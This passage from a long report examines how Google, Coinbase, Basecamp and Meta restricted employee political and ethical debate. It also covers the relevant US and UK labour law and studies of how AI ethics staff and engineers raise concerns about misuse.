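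In the largest protest, on 1 November 2018, about 20,000 employees in 50 cities walked out over Google's handling of sexual harassment. The New York Times had reported that Google paid Andy Rubin, a former executive, $90 million when he left, despite finding a misconduct accusation against him credible. Rubin disputed parts of the report. The protesters won an end to forced arbitration, which had required employees to settle disputes with the company privately, but not a worker representative on the board. In April 2019 two of the organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliation, which it denied.

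Some of the other successes were more partisan. Google stopped sponsoring a conservative political conference after liberal employees objected. It also disbanded an AI ethics council after staff protested the appointment of the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A conservative employee could reasonably have concluded that the open forums worked better for liberals than for conservatives.

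### The guidelines of 2018 and 2019

Google issued its first explicit rules for internal discussion in June 2018, the month it gave up Maven. Engadget's *Google hopes to quell internal fighting with new rules* (2018) reported that employees could face discipline for attacking colleagues, discriminating against them or joining discussions that disrupted work. The wording was reportedly vague, and the volunteers who moderated the forums had to interpret it. Google also reminded staff that their posts might come out in court or reach outsiders, according to City A.M.'s *Google threatens to discipline employees who troll people*.

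Google's guidelines of 23 August 2019 limited both what employees discussed at work and how they discussed it. They discouraged "raging" political debate and told employees that their main responsibility was their work, "not to spend working time on debates about non-work topics", as Morris quoted. They also forbade insults against colleagues, business partners and public figures. Soave (2019), in *Google Cracks Down on Employees' Political Speech*, reported that a spokesperson had confirmed that public figures included elected officials such as President Trump. Employees could no longer hold heated debates that urged colleagues to vote for or against a candidate. However, Axios' *Google curbs politics at work with new guidelines* (2019) noted that Google had not banned political conversation and had left supervisors to manage upsetting or distracting topics.

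SHRM reported that Google decided penalties case by case and could close a forum, withdraw someone's right to post or take disciplinary action. The flagging tool took one click but was not anonymous. When Gizmodo asked how Google would decide whether a debate was "raging", a spokesperson said that the new community management team would have to assess it. An employee might therefore learn that a debate broke the rules only after joining it.

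Google's rules allowed employees to criticise company projects but asked them to speak with "good information", and added, "Don't assume you have the full story". They also warned against misleading statements that could undermine trust in Google's products. It is fair to ask for accuracy, but management decides how much staff know about a secret contract. Before the post about Maven, an employee who followed this rule would have had too little information to criticise the contract.

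Google blamed its size as well as incivility. A spokesperson said the old procedures were inadequate for a workforce of more than 100,000, according to Business Insider's *Google's new community guidelines tell employees not to talk politics*.

Over the following months, beyond issuing the guidelines, Google removed memes and questions about its hiring of a former Department of Homeland Security official and cut the number of TGIF meetings, blaming leaks, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). Employees also accused it of building a tool that automatically reported anyone who created a calendar event with at least 100 participants or more than 10 rooms, which they saw as a way to watch for organising.

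### The settlement and the November firings

In September 2019 Google settled Cernekee's complaint with the labor board. It agreed to withdraw his 2015 warning and to post notices confirming that staff could discuss pay, hours and working conditions with each other and with the press. It did not have to admit breaking the law or rehire Cernekee, whom it had fired in 2018. Google said it fired him for misusing company equipment, while he said it was for his conservative views. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg Law that the settlement contained "absolutely no mention of political activity" and left the August guidelines unaffected. The notices clearly supported an employee who wanted to argue about diversity policy, but did not mention objections to a customer's use of AI.

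On 25 November Google fired four engineers: Rebecca Rivers, Laurence Berland, Paul Duke and Sophie Waldman. All four had been active in labour organising, according to The Press Democrat's *Google fires 4 workers active in labor organizing*. Rivers had protested against US Customs and Border Protection's trial of a Google cloud product, and Berland against YouTube's handling of hate speech.

Google's security team explained the firing of four employees in a memo to all staff, reprinted in South China Morning Post's *Google fires four employees, including staffer tied to protests*. The team accused the four of "systematic searches for other employees' materials and work" and said they had continued after being reminded of the rules. According to the team, one had set up alerts on colleagues' calendars, including their medical appointments, and details had then reached outsiders. Some of those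 colleagues had said they felt unsafe, the team wrote. It denied that Google had fired anyone simply for looking at documents or calendars in the ordinary course of their work.

Rivers and Berland had given their side at a rally three days earlier, while Google had them on leave. Rivers said that she had never opened a document marked "need to know" or shared one with anyone without access. Berland admitted viewing other teams' calendars but said that every employee could see them. He called the suspensions retaliation: "They want us afraid, and they want us silent." Bergen and Eidelson (2019) reported that the four planned to file complaints with the labor board. In December 2020 the board issued a formal complaint accusing Google of interfering with protected organising, but it had not yet ruled on the accusation.

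Both accounts can be partly true, since Google may have faced a real breach of privacy and also been glad to lose some of its critics. In either case, it relied on its data-security policy, not its guidelines on political debate. Colleagues who went quiet afterwards may have feared retaliation or been unsure which documents they could open, rather than believing that politics had no place at work.

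### Whether Google was responding to Maven

Some evidence supports reading these events as a single story, in which Google lost a contract because of its employees' protests and then restricted the forums that had made the protests possible. Business Insider thought the passage about "good information" was obviously aimed at curbing activism over projects such as Dragonfly. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Axios, linked the guidelines to rebellions over matters such as government contracts.

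Soave thought instead that Google was reacting to conservatives' complaints of bias. In 2018 Breitbart News had published a video of a company meeting at which Brin called Trump's election "deeply offensive". Trump accused the company of rigging news results, and in the summer of 2019 Cernekee spoke publicly about bullying on its message boards. Google therefore had good reason to stop its staff from insulting the president on its own servers. The rule about public figures makes sense as a response to these complaints, but it would not have stopped the Maven letter.

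The timing also suggests that Google was responding mainly to quarrels among employees. It published its first guidelines only weeks after the Maven campaign peaked, but they dealt mainly with trolling, discrimination and personal attacks, which employees had been complaining about since 2017. If Google had mainly wanted to prevent another such campaign, it could have restricted criticism of contracts then. Instead it gave the protesters much of what they had asked for, and in 2019 it still told staff they were free to question the company's activities.

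The written rules against political debate therefore seem to be mostly a response to quarrels over diversity, Trump and personal abuse, though one passage was aimed at people who criticised projects. Google seems to have responded to Maven and Dragonfly more with secrecy, by controlling information more strictly and holding fewer open meetings. If staff raised fewer misuse concerns after 2019, confidentiality and fear of retaliation could explain the drop at least as well as an apolitical norm. None of the big protests concerned a catastrophic risk, so we can't compare how Google would have treated a protest about one.

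Whatever Google intended, its moderators could apply the new rules to concerns about government work, and they did so with the posts about the Homeland Security official. By the end of 2019, a campaign like the one against Maven would have been harder at almost every step.

| What the Maven protesters did in 2018 | What they would have faced by the end of 2019 |
|---|---|
| Revealed the contract in an internal post | A stronger warning against misusing sensitive information, and the example of four dismissals |
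| Signed a letter to the chief executive | Permission to question company activities, with a warning to have "good information" |
| Posted mocking memes | One-click flagging, and moderators who had already removed memes about a government-related hire |
| Asked about Maven at TGIF every week | Fewer meetings, and a company that had deleted unwelcome questions |
| Organised colleagues in large numbers | A calendar tool that, according to employees, reported big events |

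The guidelines left the most room for the letter, but few people would sign a letter about a contract they had never heard of.

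## Bans on political talk at Coinbase, Basecamp and Meta, and the law, 2020 to 2022

Google's 2019 guidelines discouraged heated political debate without banning political talk. Coinbase, Basecamp and Meta went further between 2020 and 2022. Coinbase and Basecamp were not AI companies, but other firms noticed their policies. Fortune (2024) called Google "a most unlikely imitator" of Coinbase after Sundar Pichai's memo against political debate.

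### What the companies asked of their staff

Roberts (2020) reports that Brian Armstrong published his September 2020 post after employees had walked out, apparently over Coinbase's stance on Black Lives Matter. Armstrong asked staff not to discuss unrelated causes or candidates, to assume good intentions in each other, and not to expect the company to represent their personal beliefs. He also told them that the company's mission, "an open financial system for the world", meant building infrastructure for cryptocurrency, though some employees had taken it to include every form of equality and justice. Coinbase might still take a position on a bill about cryptocurrency, but not normally on one about health care or education.

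Within a week, Armstrong offered a severance package to anyone who disagreed with the policy and wanted to leave. Input reported that it included four to six months' pay, depending on length of service, and six months of health insurance. About 60 of 1,200 employees (5 per cent) took it, CoinDesk reported, and Armstrong expected a few more to do so. Those who stayed could still talk about politics in separate chat channels, but not in the general ones.

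Basecamp, which makes project-management software, had 57 employees when its chief executive, Jason Fried, announced a similar ban in April 2021. Staff could no longer hold "societal and political discussions" on the company account they used for work. His co-founder, David Heinemeier Hansson, told them that they could continue on outside apps such as Signal, and that anyone who broke the rule by mistake would get a gentle reminder. They could still discuss politics that affected the business, such as antitrust, privacy and employee surveillance.

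Fried abolished staff committees in the same post and told employees to stop dwelling on past decisions. He wrote that responsibility for "negotiating use restrictions and moral quandaries" would return to him and Hansson. Use restrictions are limits on what customers may do with a product, so the founders were taking back decisions about misuse as well as banning political talk. Basecamp then offered departing staff up to six months' salary, according to ITPro's *Basecamp loses a third of its staff*. At least 20 people, more than a third of the company, said they would accept.

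Meta's rules of December 2022 let employees discuss vaccines, abortion, gun rights, pending legislation, elections and political movements only if their job required it, according to Robison (2022) in *Meta bans staff from discussing ‘very disruptive’ topics*. The company could still post about these subjects where they concerned Meta, and the rules did not cover employees' own social media accounts. Meta had already restricted discussion of abortion in 2019, as Lodewick (2022) reported in *Meta quietly banned abortion talk among Facebook workers in 2019*.

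### The business case

Armstrong argued mainly that Coinbase would do more good by focusing on its products than by taking up other causes, because a company has limited time and hard problems take a talented group a decade or more. He said that internal strife had hurt productivity at Google and Facebook, but gave no figures. Lori Goler, Meta's head of people, acknowledged to staff that Meta would "no longer allow for every type of expression at work", in exchange for respectful and productive discussions.

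The companies also argued that political debate divides colleagues without changing their minds. Hansson once thought such discussions were healthy, but came to believe that no comment thread could resolve differences in fundamental political beliefs. He thought the problem was worse for people who worked remotely and had little trust in each other. Armstrong said that people who agree on a problem may still disagree about how to solve it.

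Their third argument was about fairness to employees with minority views. Armstrong wrote that activism outside the mission would conflict with Coinbase's principle of inclusion, because its staff held many different opinions. Fried said that employees shouldn't have to wonder whether staying out of a debate made them complicit or whether joining it made them a target. An incident at Basecamp that week gives this argument some support. Platformer's *How Basecamp blew up* describes a meeting about the new policy at which Ryan Singer, the head of strategy, disputed a claim that "we live in a white supremacist culture" and complained that dissenters got called Nazis. Several colleagues were furious. Fried suspended Singer half an hour after the meeting, and Singer resigned over the weekend.

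These arguments are reasonable for keeping elections and abortion out of a work forum, but weaker for excluding a dispute about a customer. A company that makes AI models can decline to take a position on abortion, but it has to decide whether to sell a model to the police. If staff do not discuss the sale, managers will decide without hearing from them.

### Who decides what is political

Critics replied that a company cannot remove politics from work, and that a ban merely lets management choose which politics to allow. CoinDesk's *Coinbase's 'Mission' Violates the Spirit of Bitcoin* (2020) accused Armstrong of wanting to be apolitical about uncomfortable subjects and political about Bitcoin. Hackett's *There is no such thing as 'apolitical culture'* (2020) and Harvard Kennedy School's *Being Apolitical Is an Illusion* argued more broadly that neutrality is itself a political position.

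Armstrong admitted that what counted as politics was "a blurry line". An engineer told CoinDesk that no one in leadership seemed able to define it, because managers were trying to interpret the same few statements as everyone else. Managers had decided that a joke channel supporting the Flying Spaghetti Monster for president was acceptable.

Basecamp is better evidence for the critics, because the argument that led to its ban was about the company's own conduct. For years, customer service staff had kept a list of customers' names they found funny, some of which were Asian or African. Platformer's *What really happened at Basecamp*, based on interviews with about half a dozen employees, found that workers had been discussing the list and the company's record on diversity, not party politics. Jane Yang, a data analyst, worried that the ban would stop staff from questioning a profit-sharing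 plan that favoured long-serving employees, who were mostly white men. Meanwhile, the founders encouraged discussion of their own campaign against Apple's app store fees.

Hansson gave a different account. He agreed that the list was wrong, but objected when employees linked it to an illustration of how small acts of bias can lead to genocide. He thought that link made a good-faith discussion impossible. In both accounts, a legitimate complaint about the company seems to have turned into a political argument. The founders then restricted that kind of argument and disbanded the committee that had been examining the company's record.

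Rules about respect can also limit criticism of a company's leaders. In January 2025 Meta removed some employees' comments about a board member from its internal forum. HR Brew (2025) quoted a staff member who told the forum that "criticizing, or antagonizing our colleagues or Board members" was against the company's expectations.

### How the rules would treat AI concerns

The three columns of rules below apply wording from these policies to a hypothetical AI lab. The first uses a line from Coinbase's culture document that rules out causes "not central to our mission". This is stricter than Armstrong's post, which ruled out only unrelated causes. The second uses Hansson's exception for politics that "directly relate to our business or products", and the third uses Meta's list of subjects.

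| Concern | Coinbase's wording | Basecamp's wording | Meta's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model marks down job applicants with foreign names | Allowed as a product fault, doubtful as an argument about equality | Allowed | Allowed, unless the post discusses a bill or a political movement |
| A police force will use the model to identify protesters | Doubtful, since one contract may not be central to the mission | Allowed | Barred if the post discusses the protesters' movement or a bill on police use of AI |
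| The lab plans to release a model that failed a bioweapons test | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless the post argues for a pending AI safety bill |

The concern about the police contract is the hardest to raise under these rules, mainly because it is hard to explain the harm without saying who is protesting. A researcher can describe a failed bioweapons test without mentioning politics. But Meta's wording could also apply to a catastrophic-risk concern if the researcher argued that the company should support a law requiring such tests. A policy specialist could make that argument as part of the job, but the engineer who ran the test might not be allowed to.

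Basecamp's wording gives the engineer worried about surveillance the most room to speak, because it names privacy as a permitted subject. But if the founders approved the contract after that discussion, the engineer would have no committee to appeal to and would be under instructions not to dwell on the decision.

### What happened after the bans

The most reliable figures are for departures, but they reflect more than opposition to the bans. Coinbase and Basecamp both paid people to leave, and one Coinbase employee worried that the package was "too good". The two companies' offers were similar in size, yet Basecamp lost at least seven times the share of staff that Coinbase did. The founders' handling of the dispute may explain much of the difference. Several employees told Platformer that they decided to quit during the meeting where Singer spoke. Huet (2021), in *Basecamp’s ban on political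 talk prompts wave of employees to quit*, reported that several people publicly blamed their resignations on "recent changes and new policies", which could include the end of committees as well as the ban.

Armstrong said that most of those who took Coinbase's exit package were not from under-represented minorities. Such employees were a small minority at the company, so that would be true of almost any large group of leavers and doesn't show that the policy affected everyone equally. Schlein, Melvin and colleagues noted in *Politics and the Workplace* (2024) that the departures included John Russ, Coinbase's highest-ranking Black executive. Turnover at Meta is weak evidence of the rules' effect, because the company had announced 11,000 layoffs a month earlier.

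The founders were pleased with the results. A year after his post, Armstrong said Coinbase was more united and had hired excellent people who were tired of politics at their previous employers. Two years after its ban, Basecamp, by then called 37signals, had just under 80 employees. In 37signals' *Listener Questions Part 3*, Hansson called the ban one of the decisions he was proudest of, while Fried regretted some other decisions they had made in the rush that followed. Basecamp's growth shows that a company can recruit after such a ban, but it is unknown whether it would have recruited better or worse without one. Harvard Business Review's *Inside Coinbase’s Mission-First, Remote-First Bet* (2025) still asked whether Coinbase's approach narrowed its pool of talent.

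Nobody appears to have published a count of the concerns staff raised before and after any of these bans. About a week before announcing their ban, Basecamp's founders deleted nearly two decades of internal conversations, which would make such a count difficult. A count would also be hard to interpret. If the people most willing to object take a payment and leave, the company will receive fewer complaints, and an anonymous survey of those who remain may find that hardly anyone feels silenced.

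### What US labor law protects

Private employers in the United States can generally ban political talk at work, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. The main federal limit is Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. It covers discussion of pay, hours or discrimination at work, even when it sounds political.

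An engineer who objects to surveillance could easily fall outside the protection of Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act. Section 7 protects a lone complaint only if it grows out of a group's concerns or seeks to start group action. The Act excludes supervisors, so it may not cover a senior researcher who directs a team. The complaint must also concern employees' own interests. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board ruled against two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they were acting for the residents. An engineer who objects to surveillance or an unsafe release on behalf of the public has the same problem. Engineers who jointly asked not to work on a police contract would probably have a better case, since they would be asking about their own assignments. Whistleblower laws protect some reports that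 Section 7 does not.

Employers can sometimes restrict even protected activity if it causes enough disruption. A Home Depot worker near Minneapolis wrote "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, on a uniform apron, and later refused to remove it while pressing colleagues' complaints about racism in the store. The labor board held that Section 7 protected the refusal because it grew out of those complaints. The Eighth Circuit threw out that decision in *Home Depot U.S.A., Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2025). It held that the unrest after the murder of George Floyd, less than seven miles from the store, justified banning the message for staff who served customers there at that time, and it left open whether the refusal was a joint action. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sides With Home Depot Over NLRB in BLM Dispute* (2025) called the ruling a blow to efforts to protect civil rights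 protests at work. An AI company would find it harder to use this defence for an internal forum that customers never see.

The board also reviews the wording of workplace rules. Under its 2023 *Stericycle* decision, it first asks whether an employee could reasonably read a rule as restricting Section 7 rights, and only then considers the employer's reasons (CDF Labor Law, 2026). A ban on discussing pending legislation looks vulnerable under this test, because an employee could take it to include a bill on overtime pay. Employers can still limit what a particular channel is for. In an advice memo, the board's lawyers applied the same test and approved a newspaper's limits on an internal messaging channel (Mondaq, 2026). They also found that staff had no protected right to make demands that infringed the newspaper's editorial discretion. That finding relied on the constitutional protection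 of editorial control, which an AI lab could not easily claim for a police contract.

These protections became less secure in 2025 and 2026. The board lacked enough members to decide cases for 345 days, until January 2026, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *After a year without a quorum*. In August, Republicans won a 3–1 majority, which by the board's tradition is enough to overturn major precedents, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) noted. CDF Labor Law considered *Stericycle* one of the precedents most likely to be overturned, and the law firm Benesch reported that the board's general counsel was already arguing against it. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reported that the first precedent the new majority reversed, in September, had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, such as protesting with colleagues.

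### California and Great Britain

California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, gives employees additional protection. Sections 1101 and 1102 of its Labor Code bar employers from making rules that keep employees out of politics, or threatening to fire them to control their political activity. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court ruled that political activity includes campaigning for a cause, such as gay rights, as well as supporting a party. The law covers supervisors and people who act alone.

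It is less clear whether the California law protects political debate on an employer's own forum during working hours. Meta avoided the most obvious conflict with the law by leaving its staff free to post on their personal accounts. An employer can also argue that it disciplined someone for disrupting work rather than for their politics. The main recent change was a law that took effect in 2025 and barred employers from punishing staff who skipped meetings about the company's political views, but a federal judge blocked it that September.

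In Great Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, the Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to treat people worse because of a philosophical belief. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), an appeal tribunal accepted that a belief in man-made climate change, and in a moral duty to act on it, could qualify. The belief must be genuine, serious, coherent, about a weighty part of human life and worthy of respect in a democratic society. It must also be more than an opinion based on current information. Pacifism could pass this test, and a belief that mass surveillance violates human dignity might too.

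The Act protects managers and lone employees, but does not require a company to host a debate or cancel a contract. In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may act against an objectionable way of expressing a protected belief, provided its response is proportionate. Separately, employees dismissed for their political opinions can claim unfair dismissal without the usual two years' service.

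Colleagues at a company with an apolitical norm may accept an engineer's concern more readily if the engineer presents it as a technical judgement about one contract's safeguards. Under the British test, however, such a judgement is probably only an opinion. The engineer would have a stronger claim to protection after saying openly that surveillance is wrong, which the norm discourages.

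## What AI ethics staff and engineers say about raising concerns

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, lost her job after a dispute over a research paper. Google fired Mitchell two months later. Many people in similar jobs, at other times and companies, brought up Gebru as a warning when researchers interviewed them.

### The paper Google wanted withdrawn

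Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the language models that now power chatbots. The paper argued that ever larger models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from the internet text they learn from, and write so fluently that people may trust them when they shouldn't. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its Google authors' names.

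Gebru asked who had criticised the paper and said if Google would not meet her conditions, they could agree on a date for her to leave. She also wrote to an internal group for women and their allies, telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because it made no difference. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately and that parts of her message to the group were not what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

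Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had given reviewers a day's notice instead of two weeks and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's supporters answered that Google often approved papers at short notice. Sundar Pichai apologised that her departure had led some employees to question their place at Google, but did not say the company had been wrong.

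Mitchell then searched her work messages for examples of how Google had treated Gebru. Google fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data outside the company. It relied on its security rules, as it had when it fired four engineers in November 2019. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

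In 2020 Google had also started an extra review for research on "sensitive topics", such as analyzing faces and classifying people by race, gender or political affiliation. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff first. After the two departures, Google promised a clearer process, with a questionnaire to assess a project's risks, and said most papers would not need extra review.

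Google objected to the paper's quality and timing but did not call it political. The paper criticised a technology that mattered to Google's business, and Gebru had criticised the company's record on diversity in the same weeks, so it is hard to say which criticism led to her losing her job. The case supports the claim that staff had reason to fear retaliation more than the claim that a norm against politics silenced anyone.

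### What ethics staff risk

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on areas such as fairness, transparency and privacy. The names below are pseudonyms.

Product teams were mostly friendly to ethics staff. Kate, who had worked at several companies, said that everyone wanted to help. But ethics staff rarely had the authority to delay a product, and managers judged teams on launches and on figures such as revenue and monthly users. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships these staff relied on. James, an intern, had three bosses in three months.

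Anyone who wanted a delay therefore had to push for it personally. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, called it risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it". Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, because he expected to end up as the whistleblower, with no protection, if a problem came to light near a launch. Threatening a launch date was enough to make them feel at risk, even if they didn't sound political. Many interviewees thought that people from marginalised backgrounds faced more of this pressure, and cited Gebru, a Black woman, as evidence.

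Other employees saw no ethical concerns to raise. Siva, a director at a large technology company, had never consulted its fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely surfaced, though academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

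*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes practitioners who felt exhausted and discouraged after their institutions repeatedly set aside their concerns about fairness or dismissed them as impractical. If these practitioners eventually stopped raising concerns, it would be because doing so seemed futile.

### Which concerns engineers could resolve

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers what ethical concerns they had had about systems they were asked to work on, without giving them a list to choose from. They collected 115 survey answers between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Military uses came up most often (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). None of the reported categories covered loss of control over AI or help with weapons of mass destruction, but the survey closed before ChatGPT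 was released, and only one interviewee worked at a big technology company at the time.

The researchers sorted the concerns by how much of the employer's business they called into question. The table gives one example at each level.

| What the engineer questioned | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A simulation of construction cranes gave wrong results | The company investigated and found a data entry error |
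| A feature | Rounding map coordinates could wrongly deny people flood insurance | The client did not care, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and the engineer quit |
| A product | Telecoms software might help the US National Security Agency track people | The engineer felt powerless and did less work |
| The company's purpose | The company made payday loans | The engineer thought there was no point in raising it |

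The crane and insurance stories came from the same engineer, so tact or courage is unlikely to explain the different responses. Several serious crane accidents had made everyone anxious to get the simulations right, whereas the insurance client wanted the rounding. Across the interviews, technical fixes worked best for bugs and features, and concerns about an organisation's main goals were the hardest to resolve.

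This makes it harder to blame a norm against politics. An objection to military work is political but also challenges what the company sells, and these interviews don't show which of the two makes it hard to raise. The engineer at the payday lender said nothing about party politics and still considered the concern impossible to raise, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business". This suggests that challenging the business can be enough to stop a concern from being raised.

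Whatever the concern, personal circumstances also affected whether engineers acted on it. Those with savings or no dependants found it easier to act. One interviewee pointed out that Indian engineers on US work visas may have to leave the country if they lose their job and can't quickly find another. Some engineers had enough leverage to insist. One refused to work on a rushed update to hospital software that could have endangered patients and told a manager to fire him if necessary. Management reconsidered.

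One respondent's company had a policy of letting staff decline work on software for military use. An engineer could then avoid the work without arguing about war in front of colleagues. But the project would go ahead with someone else, and managers might never hear the engineer's concerns about it.

The interviews give mixed support to the argument that a more harmonious workplace helps people speak up. Trust and respect made it easier for some engineers to act on a concern, but others found it harder to object to a friendly boss. One said working remotely helped because he cared less what his manager thought. Another respondent did not want to judge colleagues for their views or be judged, and feared that careless discussions of ethics could make a workplace hostile. Brian Armstrong gave a similar reason for limiting political talk at Coinbase.

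### What teams treat as out of scope

Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024), in *Power and Play*, studied what gives employees a "license to critique", the sense that they may criticise what their team is doing. The participants were 12 employees in three teams at two technology companies and, for comparison, four members of an activist group. Each group spent 90 minutes playing a card game about what could go wrong with AI products. All but one of the players then gave an interview comparing the game with ethics discussions in their own team.

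One woman, whose team gave ethical guidance on her company's products, said she would start a conversation only about a "significant enough concern". On another team, a researcher who had heard that she was too negative was saving her disagreements for the subjects she felt most strongly about. A high threshold may keep meetings short, but it would also stop staff from raising early suspicions.

Teams also avoided subjects by treating them as out of scope, which let them drop a concern without saying it was wrong. One participant said that when someone raised the climate impact of language models in a large meeting, the point fell on "deaf ears". Another discussed privacy and fairness with her whole group, but discussed job losses to AI with only some of them. During the game, a third talked about surveillance software on employees' laptops, but would not have done so with managers in the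 room.

Colleagues might call climate, labour and surveillance political, so these examples fit an apolitical norm. But the same teams also avoided discussing harms that sounded far-fetched. One participant enjoyed dystopian fiction but would not have brought its themes to an ethical impact review, where she did not feel free to explore very unlikely harms. Engineers elsewhere dismissed some worries as edge cases that would never happen. A warning about a model escaping human control would probably have seemed too far-fetched as well, unless the company had already decided to take the risk seriously. The limits that Widder and colleagues (2024) describe therefore don't clearly favour catastrophic-risk concerns over misuse concerns.

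Company guidelines can put misuse out of scope without mentioning politics. Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022) argues that ethics guidelines usually cover how engineers build a system, not how customers use it. By the time engineers apply them, someone senior has often already decided to build the system for a particular client, and the people in charge of ethics may have no power to refuse. An engineer could therefore follow every guideline and still build a surveillance tool.

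The labels companies choose may also stop staff from noticing problems. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a data scientist who, when asked about responsible AI concerns on a project, immediately said there were none. The researchers suspected that staff associated the term with gender and race, and so overlooked privacy and safety in projects that involved neither. Similarly, when developers interviewed for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) were asked about "AI safety", they talked about engineering failures such as privacy leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements produced by a model. A company that asked such staff to report "safety concerns" might hear nothing about a customer's plans.

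*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene on ethical grounds but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they made. National culture may also affect which concerns practitioners have. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a 2026 review by Deng, Balayn and colleagues, describes a comparison in which American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners were more optimistic. Wider acceptance of government surveillance in China seemed to have made practitioners there less aware of privacy as a problem.

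### How staff reword their concerns

The business students in Sonenshein's experiment replaced moral reasons with economic ones, and AI staff describe doing the same deliberately. Kate rarely said "ethics" or "fairness" to product teams because she found the words loaded, so she told them she was there to help them make a better product. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that staff also tried to win support by promising long-term profit and a better reputation, pointing to customer demand, or citing regulation.

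Privacy is one of the easier subjects to raise, probably because it is regulated. Four surveys in the review compared practitioners' priorities, and privacy came first in all of them. Deng and colleagues connected this with existing privacy laws. An engineer who finds that a product leaks customers' data can tell a manager that the company may be breaking the law, but one who objects to a lawful surveillance contract can't make that argument.

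Presenting an ethical concern as a practical problem can work. A researcher interviewed by Widder and colleagues (2023) worried that a facial identification project, which would work out who was in a picture, could lead to bias and surveillance. He persuaded managers to switch to verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person, by saying that the team had too few people for the harder task. But if the managers remembered only the staffing problem, they could have gone back to identification once they hired more people.

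A manager can also agree with a concern but refuse to act on it because of the work involved. Another interviewee's manager wanted an app to track employees' locations at all times, although most had installed it on their own phones. The engineer suggested switching off the tracking whenever employees left the work site. The manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the solution as too much work.

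Staff who make a financial case for an ethics concern may need evidence that nobody has. James's job as an intern was to show that his company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity on its platform unchecked than by slowing it down. He saw no evidence strong enough to show this while he was there. Widder (2024) warns in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* that ethics work built around numbers can push aside what people know from experience. For surveillance, that might include the testimony of people the police have tracked, which a product team would struggle to turn into a metric.

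If an engineer presents surveillance as a quality problem, the obvious complaint is that the model identifies the wrong people, and the company can respond by making it identify people more accurately. A bioweapons concern loses much less when presented this way, because most companies already consider a model faulty if it gives dangerous instructions. In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said that arguments about profit tended to produce superficial compliance instead of real change.

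### What developers say they would do

Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the wider Bay Area in mid-2024. They asked what the developers would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that someone could use to surveil citizens. Seventy-four per cent said they would still build it, and 26 per cent said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

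The survey measures willingness to comply better than willingness to raise concerns. The 74 per cent may include developers who would object to a feature and then build it, and the 26 per cent combines people who would take the problem to someone more senior with people who would simply refuse. What people do under real pressure may also differ from what they tell a pollster.

About 52 per cent of respondents called themselves left-leaning and 14 per cent right-leaning. Over half of centrists were neutral or unsure whether technology influences democracy, compared with under 20 per cent of those who leaned left or right. The left-leaning group put more emphasis on technology's harms than the right-leaning group, but around 80 per cent of both reported ethical dilemmas at work. Managers who assume that ethical objections come only from the left would therefore probably misjudge their staff,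 though the right-leaning figure is based on only about 59 people.

Developers at small startups were also more likely than those at large firms to say that their product was harming society overall (38 per cent compared with 11 per cent). Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that startups may make riskier products, or that employees of big firms may be more cautious about admitting harm. Edmondson faced the same ambiguity when the best-led hospital units in her study reported the most errors, which could have meant either that they made more errors or that their staff were more willing to report them.

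Deng and colleagues found that until about 2022, fairness testing usually depended on individual advocates or followed a public scandal, whereas more recent studies describe established procedures and dedicated roles. Staff who want to report a biased model should now find it easier to get their concerns heard. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies, including recent ones, mention that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development.

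### Who is missing from the studies

The people most afraid to speak are probably the least likely to talk to a researcher. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four participants refused to be recorded. Widder and colleagues (2024) found that many teams would not give them access because the work was sensitive. By contrast, the engineers in the 2023 study volunteered because they had an ethical concern to describe, so the number who mentioned military work does not measure how common that concern is among engineers.

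The samples also include few, if any, people who test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. Most of the evidence comes from responsible AI staff and ordinary software engineers, whose concerns are mainly about fairness, privacy and how customers use the technology. It shows that staff meet resistance when their concerns threaten a launch or a contract, but not whether someone researching bioweapons risks at the same company would meet less.

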